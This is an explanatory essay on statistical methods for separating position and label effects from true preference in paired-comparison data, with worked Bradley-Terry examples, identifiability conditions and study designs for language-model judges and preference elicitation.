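# Separating position effects from preference in paired-comparison data

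## How a paired comparison mixes preference with position

In a paired comparison, a person or a machine faces two options and picks one. Psychologists and statisticians have worked with such choices for about a century, partly because people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Researchers now also give paired comparisons to language models, programs that take in text and write a reply. The two options have to be presented in some order, and that order can change which one is picked.

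In this example, a chooser (any person or model that makes the comparison) compares options i and j many times. The chooser picks i 90% of the time when i comes first and 40% of the time when i comes second.

| Order | Takes i | Takes j |
|---|---|---|
| i first, j second | 90% | 10% |
| j first, i second | 40% | 60% |

We would conclude that the chooser strongly prefers i if we saw only the top row, and mildly prefers j if we saw only the bottom row. We want to know whether the chooser prefers i at all and, if so, by how much.

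An option's slot is its place in the presentation. In the first slot, i wins 90% of the time and j wins 60%. In the second slot, i wins 40% and j wins 10%. So i does better than j in each slot. A chooser with no preference would pick the first slot equally often whichever option was there, and a chooser unaffected by order would pick i equally often in both orders. This chooser fits neither description. If the first slot helps i and j equally, the chooser prefers i.

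How strongly it prefers i is a harder matter. "Strongly" needs a scale, and preference and position have to sit on the same one.

### Two models of choice

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive number π, its worth, and sets the probability that the chooser takes i over j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). An option with three times the worth of its rival wins three times in four. The model becomes simpler on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If s_i stands for the logarithm of π_i, then

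log-odds of choosing i over j = s_i − s_j

On this scale, 0 is a probability of 50%, 2.197 is 90% and −2.197 is 10%. The scale has no ends, so no shift along it can move a probability below 0% or above 100%.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to sensory testing, where tasters judge better and tire less with few samples in front of them. In one early example, two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on different diets. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways of deriving it. One of the simplest requires odds to multiply along a chain, so that if i beats j at 2 to 1 and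 j beats k at 3 to 1, then i beats k at 6 to 1. Only the Bradley-Terry form meets this requirement for every set of options.

The other classic model is older and starts from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always give the same verdict, and concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. In his model, the impression an option makes varies between occasions, following a normal distribution centered on the option's scale value, and the chooser picks the option that makes the larger impression. If the impressions are independent and have the same standard deviation, which is used as the unit of measurement, the chooser picks i over j with probability Φ((s_i − s_j)/√2), where s_i and s_j are the scale values and Φ is the standard normal cumulative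 distribution function.

Thurstone defined his scale as whatever spacing of the options makes the impressions normally distributed, and he wrote that if it had any physical reality, "we certainly have not the remotest idea what it may be like." The same caution applies when the chooser is a machine. Both models describe how often a chooser picks one option over another, and neither requires the chooser to hold a number for each option internally.

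Both models use a smooth S-shaped curve to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The curve is logistic in Bradley-Terry and normal in Thurstone. Both Bradley and Hamilton et al. report that the two models give very similar results in practice. The example uses Bradley-Terry from here on because its log-odds form makes the arithmetic easier.

In both models, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so the zero point is a convention, and analysts often make the scores sum to zero or fix one option at zero. As Cattelan points out, two people can therefore make identical choices even though one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Paired choices alone cannot distinguish these two people. For a single pair, the only quantity left to estimate is the preference gap, d = s_i − s_j.

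### Adding a constant for position

Neither basic model has any place for order. The simplest repair adds one constant b, the position effect, which pushes the log-odds toward whichever option sits in the first slot:

log-odds of choosing i when i comes first = d + b

log-odds of choosing i when i comes second = d − b

The sign changes because j gets the advantage of the first slot when i comes second. A negative b means the chooser favours the second slot. Sports statisticians treat home advantage in much the same way. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this form for language models that compare answers, with a separate b for each model.

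A constant shift in log-odds always keeps the probability between 0% and 100%, but a constant shift in percentage points can push it outside that range. Percentage points work for this pair, where i wins 65% of the time on average, plus or minus 25 points for position. But if the chooser would otherwise take an option 95% of the time, adding 25 points would give 120%. Whether one log-odds shift holds across many pairs has to be checked against data.

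Write p1 for the probability that the chooser takes i when i comes first, and p2 for the probability when i comes second. The solution takes a few lines:

- p1 = 0.90 gives odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.197, so d + b = 2.197.
- p2 = 0.40 gives odds of 2/3 and log-odds of −0.405, so d − b = −0.405.
- Adding the two equations gives 2d = 1.792, so d = 0.896.
- Subtracting them gives 2b = 2.602, so b = 1.301.

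Setting b to zero converts d back into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.896)) = 0.71. Without a position effect, the chooser would pick i about 71% of the time, at odds of roughly 2.4 to 1, which is a moderate preference. This 71% is a model's estimate and can't be observed directly, because options presented one after the other always have an order. It differs from the plain average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%, because it comes from averaging log-odds rather than probabilities.

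The position effect b in this example is larger than the preference gap d, so the majority choice switches from i to j when the options trade places. If b were smaller than d, i would win most of the time in both orders. With this value of b, a chooser that liked two options equally would take the one in the first slot 78.6% of the time and the other 21.4%. *OSCAR* (2026), another paper on language models that compare answers, expresses the position effect as a net first-slot preference, tanh(b/2), which is the difference between those two shares, here 0.57.

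Thurstone's curve changes the result by only about one percentage point. The normal deviates for 0.90 and 0.40 are 1.282 and −0.253, half their sum is 0.514, and the corresponding probability is 0.70.

If someone had collected only the comparisons with i in the first slot, the data would determine only the sum d + b = 2.197. That sum fits a chooser with a preference gap of 2.197 and no position effect, a chooser with no preference and a position effect of 2.197, and a chooser that prefers j (d = −1) but strongly favors the first slot (b = 3.197). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) states as a formal result that the two orders together fix both quantities, while a single order confounds them. (It writes the log-odds as 2θ ± 2β, so its θ and β are half of d and b.) Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't help, because, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM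 Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out, the extra data only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

The model has two unknowns, d and b, so it can exactly fit the two probabilities from any single pair, as long as neither probability is 0 or 1. An exact fit to one pair is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

### Order effects in people and in language models

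Order affects people's comparisons as well as those of language models. Gustav Fechner observed in 1860 that when people compared two weights, the order in which they lifted them affected their judgement. According to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, later researchers found such "time-order errors" in hearing, vision and taste. In *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020) attribute the overestimation of one stimulus to two effects of order, which can change how large the stimulus seems and bias the judgement about it.

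Human data also suggest that a single constant b may not be enough. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, review many experiments in which order changes how finely people discriminate, in addition to any constant bias toward one slot. Standard models based on differences cannot easily account for this. In the notation above, the same gap d would affect the log-odds more in one order than in the other, which a constant shift in the log-odds would not capture.

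The order of two options can affect a language model's answer both when the model reads them and when it replies. The model receives the question and both options as one string of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the usual design, it processes each token using only what came earlier, so the first option can affect how it reads the second, but not the reverse. It then replies with a token of its own, often a label such as "A" or "B". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes token-level bias, a lean toward a particular label because that token is common in text, from positional bias, a lean toward a particular place in the list. Its experiment moved the correct answer through all four places in multiple-choice questions and found that some models avoided option D. Because D was always in fourth place, the experiment could not show whether the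 letter or the place caused this.

Position alone can produce an apparent preference. *Maya a1* (2026) examines Laya, a model that computes a score for each option instead of writing a label. A note in Laya's code records that five identical options received scores that spread by 3.59. On the log-odds scale, a gap of that size corresponds to odds of about 36 to 1. *Maya a1* points to training as a likely source, since a model can learn to favor certain positions if right answers appear there more often.

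The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models that compare answers and measured how far each model's share of first-slot verdicts was from one half. This ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The chooser in the running example takes the first slot 75% of the time over both orders, so it would score 0.25, worse than any of the 21. The measure also depends on how lopsided the pairs are, so it is no substitute for b. Frontier and reasoning models did better as a group but were not free of the effect. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the effect shrinks with model size and when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

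The favoured slot is not always the first. Katoch and colleagues note that the direction of the effect varies between models, and they report a lean of −0.165 toward the second slot in verdicts on the benchmark MT-Bench. Their printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign may be a misprint, since an upper end of −0.076 would centre the interval on the estimate.

Researchers give language models paired comparisons for two purposes. The more common one is to have a model, called a judge, compare the quality of answers that other models wrote. OSCAR describes this as a standard way to evaluate language models. People can check a judge for errors by comparing the same answers themselves. Cai and colleagues do this, and they stress that a judge can still disagree with people after its position effect is removed.

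The other purpose is to find out what a model itself prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility scale to their choices. It found that order effects are rarer in larger models but remain even in frontier ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same Thurstonian approach for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and every fitted scale predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The scales predict well, but there is no independent record of a model's preferences to check them against. Human raters can't correct the error if an analyst mistakes a bias toward the first option for a preference, so the safeguards have to be built into the questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, labels the options with two random letters, and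 repeats each question several times.

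## What to vary when collecting the comparisons

Swapping the order, changing the letters and repeating the question each guard against a different error. Each also multiplies the number of calls to the model, so on a limited budget it helps to know which error each one guards against.

### Both orders or a random order

The full design shows every pair in both orders. A cheaper design shows each pair in only one order, chosen by a coin toss. This halves the number of calls, or covers twice as many pairs for the same money.

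For a single pair, the coin toss is no better than a fixed order, because the data in the running example show only one of the two figures, 90% or 40%. Across many pairs the errors partly cancel, because each option comes first about half the time, but some imbalance remains. If each of 20 options meets the other 19 once, an option comes first 9.5 times on average with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the option that comes first most often will typically do so 13 or 14 times. Assigning the orders deliberately, so that every option comes first 9 or 10 times, avoids this imbalance without adding comparisons.

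One variant is to toss the coin again before every call. With 100 calls on this pair, the share for i has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for 50 calls in each order. The coin-toss version would need about 38% more calls to be equally precise.

Randomising the order stops the position effect from favouring any option on average, but every answer still contains the effect. With only one order per pair, an analyst can't solve for d and b pair by pair and has to assume that b is the same for all pairs. The design also has to meet a rank condition that Cai and colleagues state.

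Asking pairs in both orders adds much more information in some studies than in others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests a model on replications of political science studies, asked every pair in both orders. In one of those studies, the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, so a single order would have given nearly the same scale. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), where language models judge answers from different model families, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. An analyst can't know which case applies without asking at least some pairs in both orders.

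It is often better to compare fewer pairs than to ask each pair in only one order. A set of 200 items has 19,900 pairs. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) arranged 200 items in a circle at random and compared only neighbours. That left 200 pairs, so they could ask each one in both orders under 50 different wordings with 20,000 calls.

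### Separating the slot from the label

If "A" always comes first, slot and label are confounded, as they were for option D in the pedagogical benchmark. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system with the same problem, which chose D, the last option, too often. Moving the option texts between the labels and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on the test questions from 84% to 92%. But D stayed in last place throughout, so the results couldn't show whether the system favored the label or the slot.

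Finding the cause requires varying the labels independently of the slots. Two orders and two label assignments make four prompts. Let c be the label effect, the shift in log-odds toward whichever option carries the label "A", and let b now stand for the effect of the slot alone. The last column continues the running example, on the assumption that the original 90% and 40% came from prompts with "A" in the first slot, and adds invented figures for the other two prompts.

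| Slot of i | Label of i | Log-odds of choosing i | Share choosing i |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | d + b + c | 90% (2.197) |
| First | B | d + b − c | 66.7% (0.693) |
| Second | A | d − b + c | 75% (1.099) |
| Second | B | d − b − c | 40% (−0.405) |

The three unknowns follow by adding and subtracting rows:

- All four rows together give 4d = 3.584, so d = 0.896.
- The rows with i first, minus the rows with i second, give 4b = 2.197, so b = 0.549.
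- The rows with i as "A", minus the rows with i as "B", give 4c = 3.008, so c = 0.752.

The apparent position effect of 1.301 is the sum of a slot effect of 0.549 and a label effect of 0.752. The preference gap is still d = 0.896. The first and last rows are enough to calculate it, because the slot and label effects both switch from one option to the other between those rows and so cancel. Someone who only wants to measure the preference can keep "A" in the first slot and swap the options.

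The serious mistake is to keep the same label on each option when the order is swapped. If i is "A" in both orders, the data come from the first and third rows, whose log-odds average 1.648, or d + c. This corresponds to 84% rather than 71%, and swapping the order does not reveal the error. Random letters do not fully solve the problem either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives an algorithm that draws two letters once per pair and keeps them on the same options through every wording and both orders. A bias toward one letter then adds to the apparent gap for that pair and cancels only across pairs. Drawing new letters before each call, or swapping the two letters halfway, would fix this.

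Four equations in three unknowns also allow one check of the model. The first and last rows should have the same sum as the middle two, and here both sums are 1.792. If the sums differ, slot and label interact, and a single b and a single c are not enough.

### What experiments have found about labels

Brucks and Toubia (2025) separate the effect of listing order from the effect of labels most clearly, in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They independently varied the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the wording and whether the prompt asked for a reason, which made 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets. GPT-4 chose whichever of these two sets was listed first in 63.21% of its answers and, among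 prompts with letters, chose B over C in 74.27%.

Replacing the letters with the symbols % and * nearly removed GPT-4's label effect, with the % option winning 54.16% of the time. But the position effect grew, and GPT-4 chose the first option in 73.35% of cases, up from 53.55% with letters. Labels that look neutral can therefore make position effects worse. For Llama 3.1, the symbols did not reduce even the label effect, and the model chose the % option in 76.73% of cases. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

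That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and newer results look different. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict, and found a lean toward the first option of only 2.1 percentage points in its screening questions. But one of its models, gpt-5-mini, leaned toward the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly and toward the last-listed by 23.3 points in a yes/no format. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-4B, pick the best of three or four images. It picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance, and follow-up tests ruled out the label letters as the cause.

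These results suggest that slot effects now matter more than label effects, but they cover few models and tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still describes the direction of the bias as disputed. It cites a finding of a lean toward "A" across 43 models, which persisted when the option order was randomized. I would not assume c is zero for an untested model.

Dropping the labels is another option, but it isn't obviously better. *Hearing the Order* (2025) removed them from multiple-choice questions for models that take audio input. The bias did not shrink consistently, and accuracy usually fell, in one case from 53% to 39%. An easier check is to label the same pair A/B in one call and 1/2 in another and count how often the two verdicts agree, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) does. High agreement is weak evidence against position bias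 if "A" and "1" are both in the first slot, because a judge that always picks the first slot would give matching verdicts every time.

### Pairs of identical options

If both slots hold the same option, the preference gap is zero, so any departure from an even split must come from the slot or the label. The log-odds of taking the first slot are b + c when "A" is first and b − c when "B" is first. With the numbers above, the chooser would take the first slot 78.6% of the time when "A" is first and 45% of the time when "B" is first. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives b, and half the difference gives c. Each option needs only two prompts, one for each label order, because swapping two identical copies changes nothing.

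Using identical answers is an easy control to run, and a failure is easy to interpret, but a pass is harder. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges identical plain answers in both orders, and they declared a tie every time. The same judges showed order effects once one of the two answers included something that looked like a citation. The tie option may partly explain this, because it lets a judge avoid the choice that would reveal its position bias, so this control works better with a forced choice. But the effect may also arise only when the answers differ. Identical pairs measure b at a gap of zero, and the assumption that b is the same at larger gaps needs a separate test.

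The control should also use the same material as the main experiment. In Blumer and colleagues' data, GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two personal names 51% of the time, but the first of two fictional city names only 39% of the time. A control that used only personal names would have missed the position effect in the city data.

### Repeating the same prompt

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. The temperature T divides the log-odds between any two tokens. At T = 1 the draws follow the model's probabilities, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

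Sending the same prompt many times at T = 1 shows how much of the variation is random. In the running example, two identical calls disagree 18% of the time when i is first and 48% of the time when i is second. One call in each order therefore can't establish a position effect, because the answers may differ by chance. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) compares reordering with resampling for models that sort items into ordered categories. Reordering changed the answers significantly more than resampling for most of the models, but not for four of them.

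Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but also loses information. Suppose the chooser in the running example is a model that answers with a single token. At temperature zero it always picks whichever item is first, so the gap of 0.896 can't be recovered from its choices. A model with no preference, which picks i 99% of the time when i is first and 1% when i is second, would leave the same record. Intermediate temperatures rescale the gap. At T = 0.5, the shares become 98.8% and 30.8%, and both d and b double. Analysts therefore can't compare gaps measured at different temperatures without correcting for this. If the model reasons before answering, there is no simple correction, because temperature also changes the reasoning.

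Experiments at temperature zero can still measure a bias across many pairs. Brucks and Toubia used that setting, and their 63.21% is a share of different questions, not the probability of an answer to any one of them. Estimating the strength of the preference for a single pair takes many repeated draws. With 20 draws in each order, the estimate of d in the running example has a standard error of about 0.44, half the size of d. With 100 in each order, the standard error falls to about 0.20.

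Repeating a prompt, however, adds little if the model always gives the same answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 82.7% of item-model combinations gave the same answer in all 33 draws, 12 of them with the order flipped. In such cases, more pairs or more wordings are more useful than repeats. Blumer and colleagues attribute between 1% and 20% of the variance in their results to wording. They attribute most of the rest to noise, but they asked each exact prompt only once, so their noise estimate also includes any tendency of particular wordings to favour particular items. Repeating a few of the prompts would have separated this tendency from noise.

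Token probabilities can replace the repeats. If the interface reports the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, one call gives the log-odds with no sampling error. *GYROval* notes that commercial interfaces rarely expose these probabilities. They are also misleading when the model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter. The probabilities then reflect only that chain of reasoning, and another sample might have reached the opposite verdict.

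Switching the reasoning off makes the probabilities usable, but it also changes how the model chooses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges had fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders without step-by-step reasoning, even where the average disagreement grew. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, asking for a reason reduced the lean toward the first option from 67.87% to 58.28%. The collection should use the mode that the conclusions are meant to cover.

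### A plan for 20 options

Twenty options form 190 pairs. The full design for one wording looks like this:

| Part | Calculation | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different options | 190 pairs × 2 orders × 2 label assignments | 760 |
| Identical options | 20 options × 2 label assignments | 40 |
| Total | | 800 |

With ten draws per prompt at T = 1, that makes 8,000 calls. Ten draws are too few to judge a pair on its own. A prompt with a true share of 90% will return the same option all ten times in about a third of cases, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. But each option is compared with the other 19 in 760 answers, and a model fitted to all the pairs at once can use all of those answers.

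A pilot could save much of this. Arrange the 20 options in a random circle and compare neighbours, which gives 20 pairs and 80 prompts, then add the 40 identical-option prompts and draw each 20 times, for 2,400 calls. What comes next depends on the result:

- If the label effect is close to zero, or only the preference matters, keep "A" in the first slot and use 380 prompts for the 190 pairs instead of 760.
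- If the answers hardly vary between draws, cut the draws to two and use four wordings, which takes 6,400 calls for the full set of 800 prompts.
- If token probabilities are available and the model answers without reasoning, ask each of the 800 prompts once.

Whichever version is used, the file should record the slot, label, wording and draw number of every answer, because win totals alone can't be split by order afterwards.

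## Which designs let preference and position be estimated separately

Showing every pair in both orders separates preference from position whenever the additive model holds. Only some designs that use fewer comparisons also do this, and an analyst can check whether a given design does before sending any prompts.

A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of the observed choices determine it uniquely. If two different combinations of scores and position effect give the same probability for every question in the design, collecting more data cannot distinguish them. This is why d and b could not be estimated separately when i was always in the first slot.

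### The exact condition

With more than two options, the unknowns are one score per option and a single order effect, b, shared by all pairs. Cai and colleagues state exactly when a design identifies all of these. A design can be written as a table with one row for each distinct question, meaning a pair in a particular order. Each option has a column, which holds 1 if the option is in the first slot, −1 if it is in the second, and 0 if it is absent. A final column, for order, holds 1 in every row. Multiplying each entry in a row by the matching score or b, then adding the results, gives the log-odds of choosing the option in the first slot.

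If the scores are made to sum to zero, they and b are identifiable if and only if the design meets two conditions:

- The comparison graph is connected, which means that a chain of compared pairs links any two options.
- The order column is not a combination of the option columns.

The comparisons must connect all the options, because two unlinked sets have no common scale. Adding 10 to every score in one set would not change the probability of any observed comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls connectedness a necessary condition for any global ranking.

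The order column is a combination of the other columns exactly when each option can be assigned a number, its height, so that in every question the first-shown option's height is 1 greater than the second's. If such heights exist, adding t times each option's height to its score and subtracting t from b leaves every probability unchanged, because the first-shown option's score minus the second's rises by t in every question. If no such heights exist, only one value of b is consistent with the probabilities.

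The proof is short because the logistic curve gives different probabilities for different log-odds, so the question reduces to linear algebra. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for any influence that can vary from one comparison to the next, with home advantage in sport as an example. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives a similar rank condition and mentions presentation order as one application.

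The same check applies to extra terms, such as the label effect c. If the label "A" is always in the first slot, the label column is identical to the order column, and the data determine only the sum b + c. With many extra terms, the check may fail because there are too few comparisons. In that case, *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) assumes that only a few of the terms matter.

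Cai and colleagues also give an equivalent test that uses no matrix. A path from option to option along the compared pairs scores +1 for each step from the option shown first to the one shown second, and −1 for each step the other way. In a connected design, b is identifiable if and only if some closed loop has a nonzero total. A program can check this in one pass by assigning each option the running total at which it is reached and looking for an option that would need two different totals.

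### Pairs, triangles and rings

Asking about one pair in both orders makes the shortest possible loop. The step from i to j uses the question with i first, and the step back uses the question with j first. Each step counts +1, so the total is 2 and the design identifies b, as the two equations in the running example showed.

A triangle can do the same without showing any pair in both orders. Add a third option, k, with a score 0.5 below j and therefore 1.396 below i. Ask about each pair in one order only, many times over:

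| Question | Log-odds of choosing the first slot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| i first, j second | 0.896 + 1.301 = 2.197 | 90% |
| j first, k second | 0.500 + 1.301 = 1.801 | 85.8% |
| k first, i second | −1.396 + 1.301 = −0.095 | 47.6% |

The three preference gaps cancel because the path from i to j to k ends back at i. The three log-odds sum to 3.903, which is 3b, so b = 1.301 and the gap between i and j is again 0.896. Other orders would also work, because b has a coefficient of +1 or −1 in each comparison and three such coefficients can't sum to zero, but they may give less precision. If i comes before both others and j before k, the coefficients sum to 1 instead of 3, so with equally precise log-odds the standard error of b is three times as large.

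Any full round robin contains triangles, so it meets the condition whichever option is shown first in each pair. Twenty options, for example, form 190 pairs and 1,140 triangles. The order within each pair can be set by a coin toss, or even alphabetically.

But the triangle works only if preference gaps add up. Suppose a chooser ignores order and has circular preferences, taking i over j, j over k and k over i, each 78.6% of the time. As Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Yet with the orders in the table, all three shares would be 78.6%, and the additive model would fit them perfectly with three equal scores and b = 1.301. That fit would imply a pure position effect, which this chooser does not have. Asking about each pair in both orders would reveal the mistake, because swapping the options would not change which one usually wins. Answers that follow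 the slot regardless of the options can also break the additive form.

The triangle has three shares and three unknowns (two gaps and b), which leaves no spare equations to test the model. Asking the same three pairs in both orders gives six shares for the same three unknowns. A round robin in single orders also has spare equations if there are four or more options, but each of them mixes the position effect with the assumption that gaps add up. The single-order design needs fewer comparisons, and it is defensible when other data already support that assumption for the same chooser and the same kind of option.

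Loops with an even number of steps need more care because their total can be zero, in which case the design fails. Suppose someone saves money by asking each of the 20 neighbouring pairs in the pilot plan's ring in one order only. If coin tosses decide the orders, ten steps will go each way 17.6% of the time, giving a total of zero. Showing each option before its next neighbour all the way round gives a total of 20, the best possible. Making every second option always come first uses the same number of pairs but gives a total of zero.

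In a star design, every option is compared only with one common baseline, so there are no loops. If each pair appears in only one order, the position effect b is not identifiable, even when the baseline comes first for exactly half the options. Randomizing the order again before each call fixes this, because each pair then appears in both orders.

### When a baseline always comes first

The failure is most serious when a study compares new options with a fixed baseline that is always shown first. Every comparison then includes both the baseline's score and the first-position advantage b, so raising the score by any t and lowering b by t leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

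Let i be the baseline, with j and k as the new options. The baseline wins 90% of its comparisons with j and 93.7% of those with k. Both of these accounts fit the two figures exactly:

| | Lead of i over j | Lead of i over k | Position effect b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline is better than both | 0.896 | 1.396 | 1.301 |
| Both new options are better | −0.604 | −0.104 | 2.801 |

Such a study is usually meant to show whether the new options beat the baseline, but here the answer depends entirely on which account the analyst assumes. The comparison between the new options doesn't depend on that assumption, because j is ahead of k by 0.5 in both rows and for every t. A leaderboard built this way can rank the new options against each other but can't place the baseline among them.

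The same failure occurs when every comparison pairs a member of one group with a member of another and the same group always comes first. Comparing a single pair in both orders is enough to identify b, and so is a triangle of comparisons, such as two baselines compared with each other and with the same newcomer. Both methods apply a value of b estimated from a few pairs to all the others, so their validity depends on the assumption that b is constant.

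### Why length is harder than position

Judges often favour long or elaborate answers, and it is tempting to treat length like position by adding a term for it to the model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work when every answer has its own score and a fixed length. Let x_i be the length of answer i, and let g be the number of log-odds the judge adds per unit of length. The log-odds of choosing i over j when i comes first are then

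s_i − s_j + g(x_i − x_j) + b

If every score rises by t times the answer's length and the length coefficient g falls by t, the two changes cancel in every comparison, so the data cannot separate g from the scores. The data determine only the combined score s_i + g·x_i and, if the orders vary suitably, the position effect b.

Position effects can be separated from preference because the same option can appear in either slot, whereas its length is fixed. If a baseline always comes first, its position is fixed too, so the effect of position can't be separated from preference for the baseline. Likewise, if an option keeps the same label in both orders, the effect of the label can't be separated from preference for the option.

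This matters less to someone who wants to know what a model prefers. If a model favors long answers, that is part of its preference, and the combined score is the right measure. The same tendency is a problem for someone who uses the model to judge quality, and balancing the order doesn't help. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, asking in both orders and taking a majority vote left biased judges at the same 61% success in finding the best answers.

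Those experiments used overviews of the Moon, built from true and false statements so that their quality was known. Some versions were terse, and others added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. To test for identifiability, Xu and colleagues fixed g at various values within 1 of its estimate, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the change in log-likelihood in nats. A loss of about 2 nats is normally enough to reject a value at the 5% level.

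They did this for 48 pools of answers from four judges. Each content appeared in a terse and an elaborate version, so they could analyse the same verdicts in two ways:

| Contents per pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each version (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| One score for both versions (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but with separate scores the extra data added no information about g. This result follows from the algebra, so the 48 pools confirm that the calculation is right but don't provide independent evidence. The test must refit the scores at each step. An earlier version did not, and it showed a large loss even where g was not identifiable.

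Giving both versions the same score works because the same content appears at two levels of elaboration, much as an option appears in two slots when the order is swapped. When the two versions are compared, their scores cancel and only g and b remain. The design assumes that elaboration adds nothing of value. That was true here by construction, but it would be doubtful for ordinary long answers, which often contain more content.

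### When the number comes from the prior

Software may return an estimate even when the data don't determine one. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. When several values fit the data equally well, the prior determines which one is returned. A penalty on large coefficients, which some regression programs apply by default, has the same effect.

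In the running example with i always first, suppose the prior for d and the prior for b are both centred on zero. With unlimited data the sum is known to be 2.197, and the prior divides it in proportion to the two variances:

| Prior standard deviation of d | Prior standard deviation of b | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 |

The true value is 0.896, and none of the three estimates would move toward it as more answers are collected. With equal priors, the standard deviation of d would also stay at 0.71. An interval that stops shrinking as the data grow can warn of this problem, as can an estimate that moves when the prior is widened. Checking the rank of the table is more reliable than either and takes almost no work.

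Xu and colleagues work out what the prior does in the case of length. If u_i is the combined score of answer i, N is the number of answers, λ is the precision of the prior on the scores and τ is the standard deviation of the prior on g, the estimate is

g = λN·Cov(u, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

The analysis therefore attributes to bias any part of the combined score that varies with length, which assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Where this was true by design, the correction raised the share of the five best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five inexpensive judges. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, humans rated longer summaries higher, and the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

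A small set of trusted quality labels can show whether the assumption helps, and Xu and colleagues propose using such a set to decide when to apply the correction. No such labels exist for a model's own preferences. If an experiment on preferences leaves b unidentified, the remedy is to ask more questions in the other order.

### Position effects in fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues asked every pair in both orders, so their position terms measure the effect of position more directly than their length coefficients measure the effect of length. They estimated one position term for each of 15 judges. The last column here converts each term into the share of verdicts for the first slot when two answers have equal combined scores.

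| Judge | Position term | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.35 | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | +1.74 | 85% |

Ten of the 15 position terms are positive and the other five are negative. Stronger judges don't consistently have smaller terms. Claude Opus 4.8's term is slightly larger than the chooser's in the running example, yet it found all five of the best answers. A large position effect does little damage to a ranking if the data include both orders and the differences in quality are larger than the effect.

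Each term is the sum b + c rather than a pure slot effect, because the prompt always called the first answer "A". Comparisons between judges are also rough, because temperature changes the scale. The open models always gave their most likely verdict, while GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0 and GPT-5.1 at temperature 1. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a single pool of 30 answers.

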